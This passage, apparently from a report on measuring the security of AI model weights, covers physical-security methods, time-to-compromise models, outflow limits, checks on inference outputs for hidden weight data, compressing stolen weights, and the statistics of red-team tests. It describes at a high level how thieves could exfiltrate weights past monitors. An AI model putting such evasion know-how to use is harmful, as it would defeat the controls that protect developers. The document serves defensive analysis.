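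An analyst who assumes a particular attacker doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is. In a Sandia presentation, *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, Wyss (2022) argues that security risk can be calculated from a probability of attack, but that the result is probably not useful for managing risk. One difficulty is that attackers choose targets partly by how well defended the targets are, so improving the defences also changes the probability of attack.

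Every design basis threat includes an insider, but the method fits insiders less well because employees may have permission to pass the barriers and know how to bypass the sensors. For insiders acting alone, Sandia's course replaced the path software with worksheets on which analysts work through possible strategies by hand. An AI company that adopted the nuclear method would also need a separate analysis for its own staff.

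### Force-on-force exercises

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team plays the design basis threat against a site's real guards. This tests detection, delay, response and fighting in combination, without multiplying separate estimates for each. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) describes the programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran after the September 2001 attacks, which simulated an attack on every operating power reactor every three years.

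The trade magazine POWER reported that guards failed to protect a designated set of targets effectively in one of 23 exercises in 2014. The resulting 96% success rate is an average across different plants, and with only 23 exercises, even that average has a wide margin of error. A plant with one exercise every three years would need decades to establish a meaningful rate of its own, and its guards and equipment would change in the meantime.

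On 3 April 2026, the NRC voted to change its security inspections. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the new approach keeps the programme's basic goals, uses about half the resources and assesses a plant's security as a whole instead of checking a list of requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the commission was phasing out inspections it led itself. The result of a mock attack depends on how hard the attackers try, so if plants take over the planning, a high success rate will be weaker evidence than it was in 2014.

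### The 2011 advice against probabilistic risk assessment

Congress wanted to know whether the government should make greater use of quantitative methods to assess security at its nuclear weapons sites. One method under consideration was probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for reactor accidents. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply that frequency by the chance that each safety system fails.

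The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011) advised the Department of Energy (DOE) against using this method to design security "at this time", mainly because there was "no comprehensive analytical basis" for listing the strategies an adversary might use or their probabilities of success. Unlike a pump that breaks down, an attacker looks for weaknesses that the designers overlooked.

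The Sandia method also has this problem. The design basis threat removes the need to estimate how often attacks happen, but analysts still have to list the paths and tactics and estimate how well each would work. The council identified three main shortcomings, in the attack scenarios that sites used to design and test their security, in how security measures depend on each other, and in how the sites work with outside organisations that would help respond to an attack.

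The council still recommended some techniques from probabilistic risk assessment for finding weaknesses, along with creative ways of thinking up attacks and regular checks on what an adversary could learn about each site. It also advised DOE to talk to Congress about how it manages risk rather than how large the risk is. A site could follow this advice and still use EASI to compare a better camera with a faster response, without claiming that its overall chance of stopping an attack is 68%.

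### The Y-12 break-in

On 28 July 2012, three anti-war activists broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the outside of the building where it stores highly enriched uranium. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) reported that one of them was an 82-year-old nun.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found "multiple system failures on several levels". Guards responded ineptly to alarms, staff had failed to maintain critical security equipment, and the site relied too much on compensatory measures, meaning temporary substitutes for equipment that wasn't working.

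The activists were far weaker than the attackers the site was supposed to defeat. Their break-in shows how far a site's real detection probabilities and response times can be from the numbers used in a calculation. Bennett and Sasser had warned that EASI's users are responsible for making sure the inputs reflect the actual system. The break-in didn't test the building's walls or how the guards would have done in a fight, because the activists didn't enter the building.

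Failures like those at Y-12 can also affect several layers at once. EASI includes a probability that each alarm reaches the guards, but treats the alarms as independent. Suppose the guards in the earlier example dismiss 40% of alarms as false. With a 300-second response and fixed times, the probability of interruption falls from 0.85 to 0.59 if they judge each alarm separately. If they dismiss every alarm on 40% of nights and none on the others, it falls to 0.51, because whenever they dismiss the first alarm they also dismiss the second.

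Even a follow-up inspection may give unreliable results. When DOE inspected Y-12's guard force a month after the break-in, the written test of the guards' security knowledge and its answers were compromised, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

Several layers can also fail together because computers now run many alarms, cameras and door locks. Gordon and Wyss (2005) considered system effectiveness well understood for physical security, and examined two methods for sites where an intruder might also attack the computers. An intruder who controls the alarm computer could silence the alarms on the fence, door and vault at once, and the probability of interruption would then be close to zero however good the individual sensors were.

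## Time to compromise for computer systems and model weights

Computer networks have alarms and people who respond to them, much as buildings do. Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, based a theory of network security on the comparison between delay and response. In this theory, a network is secure if

P > D + R,

where P (protection time) is how long the defences hold an attacker, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender takes to react and stop it.

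Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. One hammer blow breaks the glass, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second (D) and the thieves expect the police two minutes later (R), so they have 121 seconds to steal what they can. Schwartau calls this the exposure time, E = D + R.

Schwartau sets P to zero for networks too, because nobody knows how long their defences will hold. In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau called protection "unmeasurable". Suppose software detects an intruder in 10 seconds. Alerting someone takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to get to a computer, and the repair takes two more. The intruder then has 9 minutes and 10 seconds. In some cases the alert alone takes 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

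### Preparation, automation and reuse

Unlike a burglar, who has to drill a safe on site and may be heard, someone attacking a computer can do most of the work elsewhere. They can buy the same firewall as the victim, look for a flaw in it at home, and then attack with a finished program that runs in seconds. If the whole job takes 30 days but only the last ten minutes involve the victim's network, P in Schwartau's formula is ten minutes.

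Reusing an exploit saves time as well as money. A burglar who has learned to open one model of safe still has to drill through each safe of that model, but a hacker who can get past one model of firewall can get past others of the same model almost immediately, and a program can attack thousands of networks at once.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006) point out in *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* that it may be reasonable to assume guards will defeat a physical attack once they detect it, but a cyber attack may be over before anyone can respond.

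Most research on time to compromise measures either the attacker's total working time or the calendar time between break-ins. Both give some information about a system's strength, but neither can be used as P, because both include time when the defender had nothing to detect.

### Experiments with students

In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring security against the attacker's effort, which includes skill and money as well as time. They argued that calendar time is the wrong measure because a computer can go a year without a breach simply because nobody attacked it. They defined security as the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort without a breach. This is one minus the probability of compromise, so their definition describes a compromise curve with effort in place of budget. They left open how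 to combine skill, time and money into one number.

Their pilot experiment used 22 Sun workstations that shared a file server at Chalmers University of Technology. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with a particular interest in computers. They had ordinary accounts on the system, so they were insiders by RAND's definition. The researchers didn't plant any flaws.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) concludes from this and later experiments that attacks have three phases. In the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any early breaches to luck. In the standard phase, attackers use established methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they must invent new methods and again seldom succeed.

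During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same however long the attacker had been trying. A team of two students needed about four hours per breach on average. If the distribution is exponential, such a team has a 22% chance of success within one hour, 63% within four and 95% within twelve. A team that has failed for ten hours still needs another four on average, whereas a burglar who has drilled into a steel door for nine minutes of a ten-minute job needs only one more minute.

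These results are least useful for a well-defended AI company, because an attacker who finds that no established method works is in the innovative phase. The students had few successes in that phase, which leaves little data for estimating a distribution.

### McQueen's model

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, tried to calculate the attacker's time from the number of known flaws in a computer and the attacker's skill. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and wanted to know how much a security upgrade had helped an industrial control system. Their model covers three situations:

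| The attacker … | Average time | Assumed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exploit that works on a known flaw | 1 working day | Beta, with a maximum of 5 days |
| Knows of a flaw but has to find or write an exploit | 5.8 days for each flaw tried | Gamma, with a peak and then a long tail |
| Has to find a new flaw or wait for one | 21 days for an expert, 193 for a novice | Exponential |

The model weights each average by the probability that the attacker is in that situation:

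T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)ut₃.

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the three average times, P₁ is the chance that the attacker already has a suitable exploit, and u is the chance that an attacker without one can't exploit any of the known flaws. P₁ equals 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of known flaws in the computer, m is the number of exploits the attacker has (450 for an expert), and k is the number of known flaws in all software (9,447 at the time).

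For an expert, the formula gives these results:

| Known flaws in the computer | Average time to compromise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 day |
| 20 | 2.9 days |
| 10 | 4.0 days |
| 1 | 5.6 days |
| 0 | 21 days |

In the model, fixing 99 out of 100 flaws gains the defender less than five days, while fixing the last one gains more than two weeks. The model assumes that an expert can write an exploit for any known flaw in about six days, so an attacker needs only one flaw to compromise the system.

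In their 2006 paper, McQueen and colleagues measured how much an upgrade to a control system would slow an attacker. They mapped the system as a graph of steps, each with an average time, and took the shortest path to the target. The upgrade had removed 86% of the system's known flaws, but the attacker's quickest route went through a computer that had lost only 42% of its flaws. The time to compromise that computer rose by 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. The time to reach the target rose by about 3% to 30%, depending on both the target and the attacker's skill. A count of fixed flaws would have made the upgrade look much more effective.

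The times themselves are weaker evidence. McQueen and colleagues chose the three distributions because their shapes seemed reasonable, and didn't fit them to attack data. They picked the average of one working day "somewhat arbitrarily", and relied on one expert's assessment of 20 flaws to estimate what share of flaws attackers at each skill level could exploit. They acknowledged that they hadn't validated some of their assumptions. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later revised the model to correct mathematical and methodological shortcomings.

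The numbers also go out of date. The 5.8 days is the average time from the announcement of a flaw to the release of an exploit in the early 2000s. If an expert now needs one day instead, perhaps with help from AI, the time to compromise a computer with ten known flaws falls from four days to one.

### Heavy tails and quantiles

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) tested whether times to compromise follow an exponential distribution, using every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one, and a Pareto distribution fitted the time to the first intrusion better. Computers that had already been compromised also tended to be compromised again sooner, whereas under an exponential model past intrusions make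 no difference.

Log-normal and Pareto distributions can have heavy tails, meaning that extremely long times are much more common than in an exponential distribution. A few computers that survive for years can then raise the average far above what is typical. These three invented groups of computers all have an average time to compromise of 100 days:

| Distribution | Half are compromised within | A tenth are compromised within |
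|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 days | 11 days |
| Log-normal (σ = 2) | 14 days | 1.0 day |
| Pareto (minimum of 1 day) | 2.0 days | 1.1 days |

A company that knew only the average time to compromise would think the three groups were equally secure. Some Pareto distributions have an infinite average, so the average measured in a study keeps growing the longer researchers watch.

The last two columns are quantiles, the times by which a given share of the computers have been compromised. A quantile is more useful to a defender than an average, because the danger comes from the attacks that succeed early. It is also easier to measure, because researchers can determine when the first tenth of the computers were compromised even if the study ends while half are still secure. And it directly gives the probability of compromise within a stated period, such as 10% within 11 days.

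Quantiles from Holm's data still wouldn't apply to an AI company. The study mixed well-defended computers with poorly defended ones, which can produce a heavy tail even if each computer's times to compromise are exponentially distributed. It also counted only detected intrusions, and a careful state attacker would try to avoid detection.

### File size divided by outflow

Finding a way into a system takes an unpredictable amount of time, but copying a large file out of it does not. The minimum time is the size of the file divided by the rate at which the network lets data leave. For weights of 2 terabytes:

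| Permitted outflow | Uncompressed | Compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days |

This gives the defender a value for P, which Schwartau thought networks lacked. It also behaves more like the delay of a steel door than most digital defences. The data has to cross the company's network, where the company can watch it, and an attacker can't do that part at home. During Schwartau's exposure time of 9 minutes and 10 seconds, a thief copying 100 megabytes a second would get 55 gigabytes, less than 3% of the file. Over a 64-hour weekend, the thief would get the whole file at that rate, but only about 12% of it at 1 megabyte a second.

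The limit has to apply to the company's total outflow, because 10,000 servers that each send 1 megabyte a second can together send 2 terabytes in 200 seconds. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of theft, in which each server leaks a small fraction of the weights, as too fast for people to stop. It also reports that Anthropic already limits outflow.

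However, a company that serves customers can't set the limit as low as it likes. A limit of one megabyte a second allows 86 gigabytes a day, but Rinberg and colleagues note that AI providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day move in and out of their data centres. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in that ordinary traffic.

### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues developed a way to slow such a thief. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer. Tiny rounding differences between runs leave only about 2% of tokens uncertain.

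In their system, a separate server regenerates a random sample of the model's answers and flags tokens that an honest run would be unlikely to produce. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the few places where honest runs also differ.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. If a company sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper is inconsistent about how often the check wrongly flags an honest token, giving the rate as less than 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of results.

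The 0.5% figure is an upper bound on the leak, because Rinberg and colleagues counted every token the check would accept and assumed that a thief could use every choice among them to carry data, which would be hard in practice. But they measured it on ordinary prompts, and a thief might find prompts for which the check would accept more tokens. The result also holds only if the checking server can be trusted, the logs are complete, and the thief can't predict which answers the server will check.

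A thief who exceeds the ceiling risks detection. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The defender may need to find many more to be sure that a theft is under way. A sample needs 12,460 answers to have a 99% chance of including at least 100 that contain hidden data.

### Compressed weights

The 200-day figure assumes that the thief has to send the weights at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much smaller a thief could make them. Companies need compressed models to run efficiently, which limits how much they can compress them. A thief can accept more damage to the model and repair it with further training after the theft.

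Brown and colleagues tested the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Approximate compression | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14-fold | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28-fold | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 5-fold | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 11-fold | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 14-fold compression, which the paper rounds up to 16-fold. The larger one lost 22 points at 11-fold, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier to compress and suggest that 160-fold may be possible for Llama-3-70B, but they based this only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test whether the model still worked. Tenfold compression of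 a frontier model is therefore plausible but unproven. It would reduce Rinberg and colleagues' 200 days to 20.

Brown and colleagues also estimated the chance that a thief finishes before being caught. If the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft each day, and copying takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. They considered a model of 3.6 terabytes, 32-fold compression and a p of 0.1%. Their estimates of how much data a thief could hide in the answers each day give these results:

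| Answers contain | Hidden data per day | Full size | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.6 GB | 16 years, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |

Compression matters most in the first row, where it makes a theft that would almost certainly fail likely to succeed. In the second row, the thief would probably succeed anyway, because a defender with a 0.1% chance of detection per day is unlikely to notice within four months. Brown and colleagues call the daily detection probability "highly situational", and they keep it fixed even when the thief sends more data, although that would probably make detection easier.

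The same formula gives the daily chance of detection that a defender needs when relying on an outflow limit. To have a 95% chance of noticing a theft that takes 23 days, the defender needs about a 12% chance of noticing it each day. If compression cuts the time to 2.3 days, the defender needs about a 73% chance each day. A company that states how long its outflow limit would delay a thief should therefore also state how much compression it assumed and how quickly it expects to notice the theft.

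Making weights harder to compress hasn't helped much so far. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the thief's cost rose by only 3% to 10%. They had more success with hidden marks that survive further training and can identify stolen weights, but these don't slow the theft.

### Other routes and failures of the limit

The outflow calculation covers only copying the weights over a network whose limit works. A 2-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive, so an employee who can copy the weights and leave the building avoids the limit. Brown and colleagues exclude this case, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude the theft of servers and storage devices.

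Backups are another gap, because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, someone who steals an encrypted backup from a different system needs only the key from the main one. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so even a limit of 1 megabyte a second would delay it by only about 32 microseconds.

The limit can also fail, because it depends on equipment and software that an attacker may be able to reconfigure. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the limit holds at 1 megabyte a second, and a 5% chance that the attacker can raise it to 100. The average copying time for 2 terabytes is still 22 days, but one theft in 20 takes only 5.6 hours. As with Holm's computers, the fastest cases matter most, and they can't be seen in the average. A company can calculate from the file size that copying takes 23 days if the limit holds, but it needs other evidence, such as attempts by its own testers to get around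 the limit, to support the 95%.

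## What red-team and penetration tests can prove

A company that claims its outflow limit holds 95% of the time can test the claim by paying people to try to get around the limit. It would take 59 attempts, all unsuccessful, to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. If the company pays for only five attempts and all five fail, an attacker's chance of getting past the limit could still be as high as 45%.

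### What counts as a trial

| Test | Who attacks | One trial | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Hired specialists who search a named system for exploitable flaws | One examination of the system | A flaw that the testers can exploit |
| Red-team exercise | Testers who imitate a real adversary, often without warning the defenders | One attempt to reach a goal set in advance | Reaching the goal, such as copying a dummy weights file |
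| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the programme's rules | Nobody counts the attempts | A report that the company accepts and pays for |

Red-team exercises come closest to measuring a probability of compromise, because each trial is a whole attack with a goal that matters to the defender. A penetration test is better at producing a list of flaws to fix, but it may find a dozen and miss the one that leads to the weights. A bug bounty counts successes but not attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. Apple has paid more than 800 researchers since 2020, but nobody knows how many others looked for a flaw and gave up.

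The success rate inferred from a red-team exercise depends on what the company counts as a trial. Suppose testers send staff 300 deceptive emails and none of them works. If each email is a trial, the attacker's success rate is probably below 1% per email. But at 1%, a real attacker who sends another 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. If the whole campaign is one trial, the company has seen only one attack fail, and the chance that the next campaign succeeds could also be as high as 95%. Under either definition, the exercise is equally weak evidence that the company would withstand a real campaign of the same size.

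### The arithmetic of clean tests

If each attack works with probability p, then n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Clean tests in a row | Upper bound on the attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
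| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An attacker who fails all ten tests may have a true success rate of zero. The 26% is only an upper bound. At any higher rate, ten failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

The number of clean tests a company needs depends on how it interprets RAND's use of "likely". If "likely" means that the system holds out more than 80% of the time, the company needs 14 clean tests. If it means more than 55%, the bottom of the range that US intelligence uses for the word, six are enough. A company that wants an 80% chance of surviving 100 independent operations needs about 1,340 clean tests.

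If a company claims that nobody with $1 million can copy its weights, one red team that does so on that budget disproves the claim. No number of failed attempts can prove it, since even 1,000 failures leave a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the chance that an attempt succeeds. A claim that a system will "likely" stop an attack is harder to refute, because a system that stops four attacks out of five will still lose to some red teams. But a successful team can also describe the route it took. If the route depends on a flaw rather than on luck, anyone else who finds it will probably get in too, until the company fixes the flaw.

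### How tests differ from real attacks

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the testers are as able as the real attacker and free to try the same things, and that the system doesn't change. When these assumptions fail, the system usually looks safer than it is.

If one team runs all ten tests with the same tools and habits, it may fail for the same reason each time. In the extreme case, the ten tests provide no more evidence than one, and the upper bound is 95% instead of 26%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic" claims.

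Red teams also have to obey the law and their contract. They normally can't bribe an engineer or threaten the engineer's family, so their failure to break in isn't evidence about an attacker who would do these things. Suppose tests show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success by technical routes, but a bribe would work 20% of the time. If the two are independent, the attacker's total chance could be as high as 24%, and further technical testing can't bring it below 20%.

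Test results are also specific to the system and setting tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. An AI company that updates its software every week has the same difficulty predicting its current security from last year's red-team results.

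### Covert tests at US airports

Airport screening is one of the few areas of security with a public success rate for attackers. In April and May 2015, staff from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general's office tested the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) passenger checkpoints. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the testers tried to carry inoperable handguns and simulated explosives, hidden on their bodies, into the secure part of the airport.

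The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that his office ran multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them. The testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training", and they tested the checkpoint as a whole, including its machines, procedures and staff (Roth, 2015, *TSA*). Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" but couldn't give the numbers, which are classified. Fortune (2015) had already reported, citing ABC News, that screeners missed the weapons and explosives in 67 of 70 undercover trials.

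If that figure is right and the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the testers' true success rate is 88% to 99%, so 70 trials are enough to show that the rate was high. The testers' lack of training strengthens the finding, because a terrorist who had prepared for months should do at least as well. If the testers had failed all 70 times, their lack of training would have been a good reason to doubt that the checkpoints were secure.

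The TSA also had its own red team, with the opposite strengths. Good Morning America quoted John Pistole, then the agency's head, calling the team's members "super terrorists" because they knew exactly what the screening protocols were. Screeners who stop such a team have probably shown that they can stop ordinary terrorists, but those who fail may still be good enough to stop most real attacks.

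Results also depended on who ran the tests. In one TSA programme, role players tested individual screeners. GAO reported that later tests by an independent contractor indicated that the TSA's data probably overstated the screeners' performance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, screeners did much better when TSA officers at the local airport ran the tests than when outside contractors did. The screeners may have recognised the testers or had some warning. An AI company that tests itself has similar reasons to doubt a good result, and can use an outside team to check it.

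### Repairs restart the count

When a red team succeeds, the company fixes what the team found, and the fixed system is no longer the one the team tested. The repair probably helps, but earlier clean tests don't automatically apply to the fixed system. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that for a safety-critical system the possible damage from a bad fix is "unbounded". They thought the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure.

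Repairs need to be tested, however much money was spent on them. When Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2014, it found that the TSA had not improved since a 2009 report on the same problem, despite an investment of more than $550 million.

A company can also get a clean record by repeating a test until it passes enough times in a row. Suppose an attack works 26% of the time and the company's fixes achieve nothing. If the company keeps testing until ten attacks in a row fail, it will need about 73 tests on average. If it then reports only the last ten, the public will see the same evidence as if it had run only ten tests and passed them all. A test report should therefore give the total number of attempts and the changes made between them.

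A test report should also explain how each attempt ended. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that records which count self-driving cars' failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. "Ten attacks failed" is a similarly coarse record, because the defenders may have caught all ten, or the testers may have been halfway to the weights each time when their contract ran out.

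Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. That time grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

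A fault that ordinary use very rarely triggers hardly matters for reliability, but it can matter a great deal for security, because an attacker who finds it can trigger it on purpose. The rate at which the fault appears in ordinary use therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of an attack.

### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much anyone can learn from a system that has never failed. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program whose failures arrive at a constant rate. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer should think that it will survive a further time t with probability

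t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has worked for a year without failure has an even chance of working for another. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failure, an observer first has to watch it run that long without failure, which takes about 114,000 years.

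A similar formula applies to separate trials. Someone who starts with no opinion about the attacker's success rate and sees ten attacks fail should put the chance that the next one fails at 11/12, or 92%. The chance that the next ten all fail is 11/21, or 52%.

Observers who do have a prior opinion need less testing, but their conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to conclude that a system has even odds of lasting a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

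*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a follow-up to the 1993 paper, explains that the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim and the confidence level, and that readers can judge whether collecting that much is feasible. The 1993 paper was not meant to set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, as some later writers had thought. Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but that people then have more reason to worry about whether the test itself is sound. The same worry applies to attacks by AI agents on simulated networks, which also make trials easier to run.

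### Stating the prior belief

If the conclusion depends on what an assessor believed before the test, the assessor should at least state that belief. A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible success rate of the attack, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the attack works at most 1% of the time". It then uses the set of beliefs consistent with that statement that is least favourable to the system.

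Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used the method to ask how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical answer is 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

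For clean tests, the least favourable case puts all of the assessor's doubt just above the limit that the company wants to prove. Write p for that limit, ε for the better rate that the assessor already has some confidence in, and θ for that confidence. After n clean tests, the confidence that the true rate is within the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that a criminal syndicate would succeed at most 10% of the time. Its assessor has some confidence, perhaps from a design review, that the true rate is 1% or less:

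| Confidence in 1% or less before testing | Clean tests the company needs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8 |
| 50% | 31 |
| 10% | 54 |

The classical formula gives 29 tests, whatever anyone believed beforehand. A company that can run only ten tests can also use the method in reverse. To end up 95% confident after ten clean tests, it has to start out 88% confident that the rate is 1% or less. An outsider should then ask where the 88% came from, because the tests added only seven percentage points.

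The method is conservative only within its assumptions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that the least favourable beliefs change with the claim and the statistical model, so a cautious answer to one question may not be cautious for another. The formula above also assumes independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption and finds that a long run of clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, because a longer run makes it seem more likely that the tests are too easy or that the assessor is missing failures.

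If the system might have no faults, clean tests no longer eventually lower confidence, but they can raise it only up to a limit. With 70% confidence that the system has no faults and a 10% chance that test results are positively correlated, that limit is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%, however many tests the system passes.

For red teams, this means that 300 failed attempts by a team that has never broken into anything may be evidence about the team's ability more than the system's security. Salako and Zhao found that in some cases a few system failures support more confidence in the system than none, because they show that the tests can detect a problem. A company could get some of the same reassurance by first giving the team a copy of the system with a known flaw and checking whether the team finds it.

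### The July 2026 breach of OpenAI

At least one outside test of an AI developer's security has been widely reported. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, who wrote that on 25 July 2026 they had combined two critical flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They also reached an internal code repository. According to Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (2026), the three researchers spent less than $3,000 on Anthropic's Claude models and reported the flaws to OpenAI, which paid them a $6,500 bounty. They needed less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

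This one success shows that a small team could reach those accounts and that repository in July 2026. Like other bounty results, it doesn't provide a success rate. It also doesn't show that the team could have taken model weights, which the press reports don't list among the things the team reached. RAND's feasibility scores include partial progress, so the breach might still count as a success there, depending on what a thief could have done next with the accounts and the repository.

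By Schechter's reasoning about market prices, the bounty also implies that the route cost no more than $6,500, at least for buyers the researchers would have sold it to. A criminal might have had to pay more, because researchers often accept less from the software's maker in return for legal safety and public credit.

### From small tests to state operations

The $3,000 that Hacktron spent on AI doesn't include the researchers' time or existing skills. Even so, three people working for less than three days roughly fit RAND's OC2 category, which allows one capable person several weeks and $10,000. An OC4 operation can spend more than 3,000 times what Hacktron spent on AI, and an OC5 operation more than 300,000 times.

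Because the compromise curve never slopes down, testers can extrapolate a success to bigger budgets and a failure to smaller ones. If a team with $3,000 can reach an employee's account, a state with $10 million can too. If 30 red teams with $100,000 each fail to reach the weights, attackers with similar skills and $100,000 or less probably succeed less than 9.5% of the time. The 30 failures set no upper limit on the chances of an attacker with $10 million, since the curve could rise steeply between those two budgets.

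Testing directly at the higher budgets is hardly practical. To show that an OC4 operation fails more than 80% of the time, a company would need 14 tests with no successful attack, each with 100 people working for a year on a $10 million budget. The tests would cost $140 million and take 1,400 person-years, and the testers would still lack a state's existing tools and legal powers. Fourteen tests at OC5 scale would cost $14 billion. Nuclear plants can at least hold force-on-force exercises at the full strength of their design basis threat, because that threat is a group of attackers that other people can imitate.

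A company can save money by letting the testers start inside its network, as if they had already found a new flaw in its firewall. If the testers fail in all 30 such tests, the upper bound of 9.5% also applies to attackers who have to break in first, provided that those attackers are no more skilled than the testers once inside and get no better starting position. A $100,000 test can therefore stand in for the later stages of a much more expensive attack. It doesn't cover a state that recruits an engineer with access to the weights or tampers with the servers before they are delivered.

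## AI tests that relate attack success to money spent

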